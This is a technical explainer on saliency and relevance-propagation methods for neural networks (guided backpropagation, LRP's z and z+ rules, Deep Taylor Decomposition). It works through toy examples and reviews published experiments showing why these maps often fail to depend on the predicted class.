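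| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |

For class A, DeconvNet drops the −2 at unit 2 but lets a signal through unit 3, which is inactive. Guided backpropagation drops both and keeps only the signal at unit 1. Its maps for the two classes, (1, 1) and (2, 2), point in the same direction, so they look identical after rescaling for display. Yet a small increase in x₁ lowers the score of class A and raises the score of class B. The random-logit check would detect this failure.

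*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, warns that both rules can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. In this example, guided backpropagation even gives x₁ a positive score for class A, although its derivative is −1.

In a network with one hidden layer, a second backward pass recovers the part of the gradient that guided backpropagation discards. Explaining −A instead of A flips the signs of the output weights, giving (−1, 2, −1). Guided backpropagation then keeps only the 2 at unit 2 and returns (2, −2). Subtracting this from the map for A gives the true gradient, (1, 1) − (2, −2) = (−1, 3).

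The choice of output also matters because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, a backward pass with a ReLU in it is no longer linear in the signal. The guided map for B − A may therefore differ from the map obtained by subtracting A's guided map from B's. In this example, B − A has output weights (1, 1, −1), and guided backpropagation returns its exact gradient, (2, 0). Subtracting the separate maps gives (1, 1).

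Guided backpropagation also lacks implementation invariance. For positive inputs, one can rewrite class A as

A = h₁ − h₃ − 2ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂)

because h₂ − h₃ = x₁ − x₂. The score at (2, 1) is still 1 and its gradient is still (−1, 3). But guided backpropagation now keeps the first and last terms and returns (1, 3) instead of (1, 1).

### Whose derivative the maps are

Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient throughout the region x₁ > x₂ > 0, so it is not a derivative of class A, even in the weak sense of a conservative field, though it may be the derivative of another function.

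With one hidden layer, that function always exists. The signal that reaches hidden unit i is its output weight wᵢ, whatever the input, so the rule always discards the same units. The others keep their ordinary gates. The map is therefore the exact gradient of the network that remains after deleting all negative output weights:

g(x) = Σᵢ max(wᵢ, 0) hᵢ(x)

For class A, this is h₁ + h₃, which equals 3 at (2, 1), where the model's score is 1. For class B, it is 2h₁. A user who reads the guided map as a derivative sees the sensitivity of a model with all evidence against the class removed.

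RectGrad has a similar form. With one hidden layer and a fixed threshold τ ≥ 0, its signal before the final multiplication by the input is the gradient of Σᵢ max(wᵢhᵢ(x) − τ, 0), where each unit adds only the amount by which its contribution wᵢhᵢ(x) exceeds τ.

DeconvNet ignores the forward gates, so for class A it returns (0, 2) at every input, which is the gradient of the linear function 2x₂. In a deeper network without max-pooling, the backward pass also uses only the weights and the chosen output, so the map is the same for every image, apart from its scale if the pass starts from the unit's activation. Max-pooling switches make DeconvNet's maps depend on the image, which explains why Springenberg and colleagues could not get recognisable pictures from it in a network without pooling.

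A second hidden layer can leave guided backpropagation without any such function. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

for positive x₁ and x₂. If x₁ exceeds x₂, the outer unit is active and sends the signals 1 and −1 to the two inner units. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and returns (1, 0). If x₂ exceeds x₁, the outer unit is inactive and the map is (0, 0).

| Rule | Value for x₁ > x₂ | Value for x₁ < x₂ | Jump · (1, 1) |
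|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The guided map's jump is not perpendicular to the boundary, so the map cannot be the gradient of a continuous function. Integrating the map from (1, 1) to (2, 2) just on the side where x₁ > x₂ gives 1, and returning just on the other side gives 0. The total around this thin loop is therefore 1, whereas the gradient of a continuous function would give 0.

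Deleting the negative weight does not make the gradient match guided backpropagation's result. It would turn f into ReLU(ReLU(x₁)), which equals x₁ for positive inputs and has gradient (1, 0) on both sides of the diagonal because the outer unit stays on. Guided backpropagation uses the gates of the original network, where that unit switches off at x₁ = x₂. This conflict doesn't arise with a single hidden layer, because deleting output weights doesn't change any hidden unit's input.

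The failure is likely to be common in deep networks. When the input crosses the boundary where a second-layer unit switches on, the true gradient jumps in the direction of that unit's gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The guided map usually jumps in a different direction because it leaves out negative paths through the unit, and trained units usually have incoming weights of both signs. One such boundary is enough to rule out any function g whose gradient is the guided map. *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics* (2024) describes the same effect in training, where changes to the backward pass can introduce a rotation that no gradient field has.

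### Recovering the image from random weights

These maps are not derivatives, but that does not explain why they look so much like the input image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the resemblance by analyzing an untrained network. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected output layer. All weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance c².

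Let yⱼ be the j-th patch of the image and wᵢ the i-th filter. Let Vᵢⱼ be the output weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen class. Up to an overall scale, guided backpropagation returns

s(x) = Σⱼ Dⱼᵀ Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] wᵢ

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Dⱼᵀ puts a patch back in its place in the image. For each patch, the inner sum adds up the filters that are active there and have a positive output weight.

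When N is large, the inner sum divided by N approaches its expected value. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this is a product of two averages:

E[max(V, 0)] × E[w 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × (c/√(2π)) y/‖y‖

The second average points along y because the sideways parts of the active filters cancel. Every active filter lies within 90 degrees of the patch y, and for each one that leans away from y in one direction, an equally likely one leans the opposite way. Only the part along y remains, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. Another class has different weights V, but they come from the same distribution, so the result is the same.

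The theorem states that the whole map is then approximately proportional to the image. This last step assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖ and ignores the image's edges. Real patches differ in length, so the map reproduces each patch divided by its own length. This makes bright areas relatively darker and dark areas relatively brighter, but the picture is still recognisable.

The gradient and DeconvNet do not recover the image in this network. The gradient's output weights are positive and negative equally often, so they average to zero. DeconvNet has no forward gate to select the active filters, so its filters point in all directions and also average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that both maps approach Gaussian noise. Recovering the image therefore requires both the forward gate, which selects filters that resemble the patch, and the backward condition, which stops those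 filters from cancelling.

The number of filters needed for an error of ε is on the order of p/ε², where p is the number of values in a filter. For 3 × 3 filters on colour images, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A fully connected layer has no patches, so p is the number of values in the whole image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the layer would need about 15 million hidden units for the same error.

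Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7 × 7, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. On a smaller version of the photograph, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

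The formula alone does not predict that last result, because 70,000 units for 12,288 input values is a higher ratio than 64 filters for 147. Overlap between patches probably also helps. With 7 × 7 filters placed two pixels apart, each pixel lies in about 12 patches, each with its own output weights, and summing their contributions averages out more of the noise.

Nie and colleagues show that in a deep random network, the signals reaching the first hidden layer are still approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero, so the same averages apply. In a random VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation reproduced fine details of the input.

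### Trained networks

The theorem does not cover trained weights, which are neither independent nor spread evenly over all directions. Nie and colleagues extend the account to them. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and is left out of the map. Higher layers remove further patches. Guided backpropagation then recovers only part of the image, which would explain why its maps for trained networks look like outlines of objects.

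The other step is to argue that the map hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues plotted the weights entering two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found very similar histograms, and inferred that the guided maps of all units in this layer are nearly the same. The map for any class is a positively weighted sum of these unit maps, so the class maps would be nearly the same too. But two units can have the same collection of weights attached to entirely different inputs, so similar histograms do not imply similar maps. The claim about trained networks therefore depends on the experiments.

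In one of these, Nie and colleagues chose two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the maps for the two classes. The average distance was much larger for the saliency map than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. In another, they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed greatly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. The saliency map's change is weak evidence of class sensitivity, since a tiny change to the image can change the gradient sharply even when the class stays the same. The guided backpropagation map's lack of change is stronger evidence that the method is insensitive to class, because the network's decision had changed.

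In a third experiment, Nie and colleagues tested which part of the network shapes the map. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once the first layer of the last convolutional block had its trained weights, loading the rest made almost no difference. Randomising a single layer in an otherwise trained network did more damage near the input. The map became blurry when the network's first layer was random but stayed clean when only the first layer of the last convolutional block was random.

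The guided map depends on what the convolutional layers respond to, and these responses feed the decision. It depends very little on how the last layers turn these responses into a score for one class, which is also why guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Nie and colleagues conclude that the maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, but their results support only this narrower claim.

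Kim and colleagues argue that RectGrad avoids this problem because its products of activation and signal are not Gaussian and its threshold varies from layer to layer. These differences mean that the theorem does not apply to RectGrad, but its conclusion could still hold. They also repeated the test with altered images. RectGrad's maps often changed with the predicted class, although for some images none of the methods responded much. Sixt and colleagues later found that RectGrad's maps, at the recommended 98th percentile, also did not depend on the parameters of later layers.

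Kim and colleagues report better results for RectGrad in two retraining tests on CIFAR-10. They replaced either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images and measured the networks' accuracy. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Ranking of pixels | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
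| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain saliency map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

Guided backpropagation performs better than the plain saliency map in these tests, but both perform close to a random ordering of pixels. Because the tests train new networks, they measure whether the highlighted pixels are useful for the task. The original network may have used other pixels.

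### The input-alignment account

Maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods often do well in occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring pixels and record how much the output changes. This is puzzling if the maps hardly depend on the weights of the last layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both the test results and the weak dependence on these weights, covering guided backpropagation, RectGrad and some rules that pass on only positive contributions.

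They define the alignment of a map R with an input x as the cosine of the angle between them:

α(R, x) = ⟨R, x⟩ / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

An alignment of 1 means the map is a rescaled copy of the input. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network, the alignment is 0.14 for the gradient of class A and 0.95 for the guided map.

These methods share what Zheng and colleagues call a negative filtering rule, which removes terms from the ordinary backward pass so that the dot product between the signal and the layer's activations rises. For class A at (2, 1), the dot product of the gradient with the input is 3 − 2 = 1. Guided backpropagation removes the −2, so the dot product of its map with the input is 3. DeconvNet does not fit the definition because it also adds signals from inactive units.

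Their first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues. In a network with one hidden layer and enough units, every negative filtering rule approximately returns the input, provided that the random weights, which need not be Gaussian, have mean zero and are equally likely to point in any direction.

The second theorem concerns deeper networks, where the signal arriving from above is no longer independent of the activations. By this theorem, if a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a backward signal proportional to the layer's activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the layer's input as the map given by a signal with independent random entries.

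If each active unit's weight vector is multiplied by the unit's activation, the sum of the results is, up to scale, the projection of the input onto the space those vectors span. No other combination of the vectors has a smaller angle to the input. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment in the layer below, a process Zheng and colleagues call cascade alignment.

The conditions of the two theorems conflict. Close recovery under the first theorem takes many more than p filters in p dimensions, but the second requires the filters to be mutually orthogonal, which is possible for at most p vectors. Zheng and colleagues rely on the fact that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the second theorem holds only approximately in practice.

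On this account, randomising the upper layers has little effect on the map because random weights also align with their inputs, so the signal that reaches the lower layers still resembles the unchanged activations there. The account also explains why covering high-scoring pixels in occlusion tests changes the output. These pixels feed many active units, so covering them disturbs much of the network, whichever class the map was meant to explain.

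In the three-unit network, setting x₁ to zero raises the score of class A, even though the guided map gives x₁ a positive value. A test that measures only the size of the change would still count this as support for the map.

Zheng and colleagues tested the cascade on VGG-16 with ImageNet images. They used a modified rule in the top layers and the ordinary gradient below, then gradually extended the modified rule to lower layers. The map aligned better with the image as more layers used the modified rule. Alignment was higher with random weights than with trained ones, whose vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length. It was highest when they replaced the backward signal at a layer with that layer's activations, as the second theorem predicts.

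Zheng and colleagues also compared three ways of drawing random weights. Vectors drawn uniformly from a ring, which favours no direction, gave about the same alignment as Gaussian ones. Drawing each entry uniformly between −1 and 1, which does favour some directions, gave much lower alignment and distorted the colours. Zheng and colleagues present the similar results for the ring and Gaussian weights as a success over the earlier theory by Nie and colleagues, which they take to predict that Gaussian weights do better. But Nie and colleagues only assumed Gaussian weights for their proof, so it doesn't imply that the ring would do worse.

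In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues set most weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer and the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps lost much more of their content than after randomisation. Guided maps therefore do not survive every change to the upper layers, but they do survive changes that leave the alignment intact, such as randomly redrawing the weights.

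Binder and colleagues had explained the effect differently in 2023, proposing that a few large activations survive randomisation and dominate both the decision and the map. To test this, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started in the lower layers, but the difference shrank to nothing in the higher layers, so large activations are not necessary for the effect.

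Zheng and colleagues propose reading these maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for pixels. To measure whether that information is enough for the decision, they feed the map back into the network as an image and compare the weighted features in the last layer with the original ones. They applied this test to guided backpropagation on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.47% accuracy, and the results fell into two groups. When the network received only the map, its decision stayed much the same for one group of images but changed considerably for the other, on which the classifier also made more errors.

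They applied the same measure to backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to force a chosen output. The map alone preserved the decision for two of the four attacks, BadNet and Dynamic, but not for InputAware and WaNet, which suggests that the triggers in those last two depend on the rest of the image.

These results suggest a possible use for guided maps, but high alignment is not evidence that a map shows what the network used. The input itself has an alignment of 1 without any model, and a random network, which has learned no features, gives better-aligned maps than a trained one. A guided map is informative in what it leaves out of the image, such as the background that the trained convolutional layers filtered out. Even these omissions do little to explain why the network preferred one class to another.

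## Relevance rules that pass on only positive contributions

Guided backpropagation modifies the backward signal at the ReLUs, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, modifies it at the weighted sums between them. LRP treats the score of the chosen class as a quantity called relevance and divides it among the units of each lower layer until it reaches the inputs. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), LRP explains the value of the output, whereas sensitivity analysis explains how the output varies locally. LRP is a family of rules that behave very differently from one another.

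### Conservation and the z rule

Suppose unit j receives the sum z_j = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below. The term aᵢwᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j. The z rule divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / z_j) Rⱼ

For each j, the fractions sum to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) describes this property, called conservation, as a constraint that follows from the aim of decomposing the output into input contributions. A ReLU passes relevance on unchanged. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance.

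For class A at (2, 1), the three-unit network starts with a relevance of 1. The hidden units receive relevances of 3, −2 and 0, equal to their contributions to the score. Unit 1 gets 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it passes (2, 1) down. Unit 2 gets 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so its relevance of −2 splits into (−4, 2). Adding these gives the map (−2, 3), the same as gradient times input.

The two methods agree on every ReLU network without biases. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the score with respect to aⱼ, and suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ throughout some layer. For an active unit, aⱼ equals z_j, so the two cancel in the z rule and leave

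Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over the active units j

By the chain rule, this sum is gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ in the layer below as well. The equality holds at the output, where the relevance is the score and the derivative is 1, so it holds in every layer down to the inputs. With biases, it still holds if z_j includes the bias, but the biases then absorb part of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues therefore count the z rule as a gradient-based method. A common variant, the ε rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

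### The z+ rule and its relatives

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the fractions in the z rule become large and have opposite signs. The z+ rule avoids this by ignoring the negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ, where w⁺ = max(w, 0)

The activations are never negative, so every fraction lies between 0 and 1. The alpha-beta rule, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, puts the negative contributions back with a separate weight:

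Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ − β aᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here w⁻ is the negative part of w. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 produce sharp, attractive heatmaps.

| Rule | Map, class A | Map, class B |
|---|---|---|
| z (gradient times input) | (−2, 3) | (2, 3) |
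| z+ | (2/3, 1/3) | (10/3, 5/3) |
| α = 2, β = 1 | (2/3, 7/3) | (10/3, 35/3) |

Under the z+ rule, only unit 1 makes a positive contribution to either class at (2, 1), so it receives all the relevance, which the rule divides 2 to 1 between the inputs. The map for class B is five times the map for class A, so the two look identical after rescaling. The rule gives x₁ positive relevance for class A, although setting x₁ to zero raises the class A score.

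Including the negative contributions does not separate the classes here. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output layer always sends 2 times the score to unit 1 and −1 times the score to unit 2. The contributions are 3 and −2 for class A but 6 and −1 for class B, and the rule loses that difference because it normalises each sign separately. The maps also sum to 3 and 15 instead of the scores, 1 and 5, because the rule conserves relevance only if every unit has contributions of both signs, and unit 1 has only positive ones.

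In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the z+ rule from a model of human visual attention. A random walk starts at the chosen output and steps down one layer at a time. It moves from unit j to unit i with probability proportional to aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺, so it never follows a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk visits it. Because the walk starts with probability 1 whatever the class score, Excitation Backprop gives exactly (2/3, 1/3) for both classes in the three-unit network.

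To compare the z+ rule with a gradient, we can divide each unit's relevance by its activation. The resulting signal sᵢ = Rᵢ/aᵢ follows

sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺ (aⱼ / z_j⁺) sⱼ

where z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit j. This is ordinary backpropagation with two substitutions. Negative weights become zero, and the gate of an active unit is no longer 1 but aⱼ/z_j⁺, the fraction of its positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input. At (2, 1), unit 2 receives 2 and −1, so its gate is ½.

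These gates change with the input even inside a linear region. For class A and x₁ > x₂ > 0, the signal at the inputs is

V(x) = ((3x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ + x₂)) × (1, 1)

At (2, 1), the derivative of V₁ with respect to x₂ is 8/9, and the derivative of V₂ with respect to x₁ is −4/9. These would be equal if V were the gradient of some function, so V is not a gradient. The map before division by the input is not a gradient either, because its cross-derivatives are 16/9 and −4/9.

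### Deep Taylor Decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced Deep Taylor Decomposition, the usual justification for the z+ rule. The method applies a first-order Taylor expansion to each layer separately. It models a unit's relevance as its activation times a positive constant and looks for a root point, a nearby input to the layer at which that relevance is zero. The expansion around the root point divides the unit's relevance among the layer's inputs.

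Moving from the layer's input a along a direction v until the unit's output reaches zero gives a root point. Input i then receives the fraction wᵢvᵢ/(w·v) of the relevance, so each choice of direction gives a different rule. Unit 2 computes x₁ − x₂, and at (2, 1) its root points all lie on the line x₁ = x₂.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Fractions for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2, −1 |
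| z+ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 0 |
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | ½, ½ |

All three rules conserve relevance. The original paper also requires relevance to stay non-negative in every layer, which excludes the z rule but not the other two. Since then, researchers have chosen between rules based on the range of values a layer can receive and how the heatmaps look.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the theory supports the rules. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, so the root point must lie in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. The method's developers hoped to avoid the gradient's instability, but the small linear regions that cause it also restrict the root points.

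Their next two results depend on whether the root points move with the layer's input. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, plus the relevance at the root point. If they move, the formula also includes their derivatives. The theory places almost no restriction on these derivatives, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can be used to justify any explanation. Deriving a rule from the theory is therefore not evidence that the rule is correct, although the output of the z+ rule is not arbitrary, because the rule fixes its own root points.

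They also computed root points explicitly in a random network with three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. With the gamma rule, which is intermediate between the z and z+ rules, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input when γ was 1. The theory requires this of all root points, and every rule they tried fell short. For 13.85% of the gamma rule's root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input, leaving no difference in output to explain. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee the theory's condition.

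The assumption of a constant factor fails even in the three-unit network. Under the z+ rule, unit 1's relevance for class A is the whole score, so the factor is A/h₁. It equals 1/3 at (2, 1) and 0.6 at (1.5, 1), although both points lie in the same linear region. If the factor were a constant c, the signal at the inputs would be (c, c) throughout the region, which is the gradient of c(x₁ + x₂). The cross-derivatives are unequal because the factor varies.

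### Why the maps lose the class

In the three-unit network, the z+ maps agree because both classes happen to have the same positive contributor. Sixt and colleagues show that in deep networks the maps become alike even when the classes depend on different units.

One backward step of the z+ rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix Z⁺ that contains the fractions in the rule. Each column shows how the relevance of one unit in the upper layer splits among the units below. The entries are non-negative and each column sums to 1. The whole backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by the product Z₁⁺Z₂⁺⋯Zₙ⁺.

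Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. After one layer, relevance that started at the first unit has split into (0.6, 0.4), and relevance that started at the second has split into (0.4, 0.6). After n layers, the two columns are

½(1 + 0.2ⁿ, 1 − 0.2ⁿ) and ½(1 − 0.2ⁿ, 1 + 0.2ⁿ)

After n layers, their entries differ by 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.04 for two layers, about 0.0003 for five and about one ten-millionth for ten. After ten layers, the result is almost exactly (½, ½) wherever the relevance started.

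Conservation alone does not cause this. The z rule could produce a 2×2 matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, whose columns also sum to 1. But after n such layers, the two columns of the product differ by 2ⁿ in each row. Negative entries preserve the difference between starting points, although in this example they also create large relevances of opposite sign that nearly cancel, which makes the maps look noisy.

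The general argument is geometric. Each column of a product Z₁⁺Z₂⁺ is a non-negative combination of the columns of Z₁⁺, so it lies inside the cone that those columns span. Every further matrix produces a narrower cone inside the previous one. In the limit, all columns point in a single direction c, and the product has rank one:

C = cγᵀ, so Cv = (γ·v)c for every starting vector v

The chosen class affects only the number γ·v, which rescales the map or flips its sign. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, which removes even that information.

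The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that converges to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the upper-layer units they represent pass relevance to none of the same lower-layer units. In a fully connected layer, any two units usually have positive weights from many of the same active inputs, so the condition usually holds.

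Relevance converges less readily in convolutional layers, because units at distant positions take input from separate patches of the layer below and their matrix columns are orthogonal. With 1 × 1 kernels, the patches never overlap, and relevance converges only within each position. With larger kernels, neighboring patches overlap, so convergence spreads between positions, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. The upper layers can therefore still influence how much relevance each part of the image receives.

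The theorem does not give a convergence rate for a network of ordinary depth. Sixt and colleagues estimated one by multiplying together random non-negative matrices that matched the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating its convolutions as 1 × 1. The columns of the product converged exponentially and were equal to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

### Measurements on trained networks

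Sixt and colleagues then tested three trained networks on 200 validation images each: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both down by the same rule and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. They drew five random vectors per image.

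All the rules they analysed this way converged to a cosine of at least 0.99, except the z rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, one alpha-beta setting. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median cosine above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

When β > 0, the alpha-beta rule's matrices can have negative entries, so the theorem does not apply. The rule still converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, so a small negative part apparently does not prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less on VGG-16, where the maps were also noisier.

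In convolutional layers, the cosine compares the channels at one position at a time, so a value near 1 does not rule out changes in the balance between positions. The other two tests do not have this limitation because they compare whole maps, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images.

In the random-logit check, the converging methods gave almost the same map for the correct class and a random one, with a similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye.

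The randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups. Sixt and colleagues randomised the layers from last to first, and the converging methods' maps stayed similar even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole z+ map, as expected from a rule whose output is c times a number. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity.

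Two methods that do not rely on non-negative matrices also converged. PatternNet replaces each weight vector w with an estimate of the signal that the unit detects, which is proportional to the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs times w. Multiplying by the covariance matrix tilts all the estimates towards its leading eigenvector, and repeated multiplication would turn them further. In VGG-16, the first singular value of nearly every resulting matrix was more than six times the second. PatternAttribution, which multiplies these estimates by the original weights, converged more slowly, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge.

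Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already observed the insensitivity to class in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied the z+ rule above the first layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet and found almost identical maps for the three most likely classes and for ten randomly chosen ones. They attributed this to the ReLU gates and pooling switches, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. In the three-unit network, the gradient uses the same gates for both classes but is (−1, 3) for one and (1, 3) for the other, which supports their view.

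### Proposed repairs

Composite LRP uses the z rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that earlier work recommended composite LRP as best practice for deep convolutional networks. Contrastive methods keep the z+ rule but subtract a second map of the evidence for something else. All of these methods can be computed by hand for the three-unit network at (2, 1).

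| Method | Map, class A | Map, class B |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP (z above, z+ below) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | (0, 1/3) | (0, 5/3) |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | (0, 1/3) | (0, 1/3) |

Composite LRP separates the two classes because the z rule passes different relevances to the hidden units, (3, −2, 0) for class A and (6, −1, 0) for class B. Sixt and colleagues found that composite LRP's maps on VGG-16 changed when they randomised the weights, but the relevance vectors began to converge as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers could brighten or darken a region of the map but not change the details shown there. In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the final convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, so the later layers can only rescale the map on an 8 ×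 8 grid.

The repair is weaker on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass starts with the same vector at every position. The last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 kernels are enough to mix them. Sixt and colleagues still found convergence across the whole image.

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed, computes

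R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

One version of R_dual spreads the class's score equally over all the other classes. Another starts from an artificial output whose weights are the negatives of the class's weights. On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while both contrastive versions highlighted only the animal that matched the class.

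The subtraction removes what the two maps share, and after strong convergence they share almost everything. In the three-unit network, the first version returns a blank map. In a large network, convergence is incomplete, so some difference remains, and rescaling makes it visible. This difference depends on the class, but it is much smaller than either map. Sixt and colleagues therefore consider the underlying problem unresolved.

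Gu and colleagues also tested the maps by covering a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measuring how much the correct class's activation fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

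The contrast helps on AlexNet but makes little difference on VGG16, where guided backpropagation has the largest effect even though its maps barely depend on the class. The test therefore shows whether a method finds an influential patch, but is poor evidence that its maps depend on the class. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a small network in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the right unit, and contrastive LRP assigns relevance to the wrong input.

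At the last layer, Zhang and colleagues subtract the transition probabilities for the negated weights from the ordinary ones, then propagate the difference down with the z+ rule. This is the negated-weights version of contrastive LRP without the class score as a factor. The subtraction puts negative entries into one matrix, but all the matrices below it remain non-negative. Sixt and colleagues predict that with more fully connected layers the maps would again lose their sensitivity to the class.

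*EVO-LRP* (2025), which tunes LRP with an evolutionary search, still subtracts a map for all classes from the map for a single class to remove the background they share.

### The test against known objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, co-written by Wojciech Samek, one of LRP's original developers, defends the z+ rule. Samek and his co-authors trained a network to answer questions about rendered scenes of simple objects, such as what colour a particular cube is. The answer to a simple question depends on one object, so a good map should place most of its relevance on that object.

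LRP did best, placing an average of 85% of its relevance on the right object. Excitation Backprop reached 80%, guided backpropagation 58%, the gradient 49% and gradient times input 43%. The best version of LRP used the z+ rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for the input. Using the ε rule in all fully connected layers worsened the results, and using it everywhere made them very poor. The paper suggests that the convergence found by Sixt and colleagues may dominate only in extremely deep networks, since it did not spoil the maps of this 12-layer network.

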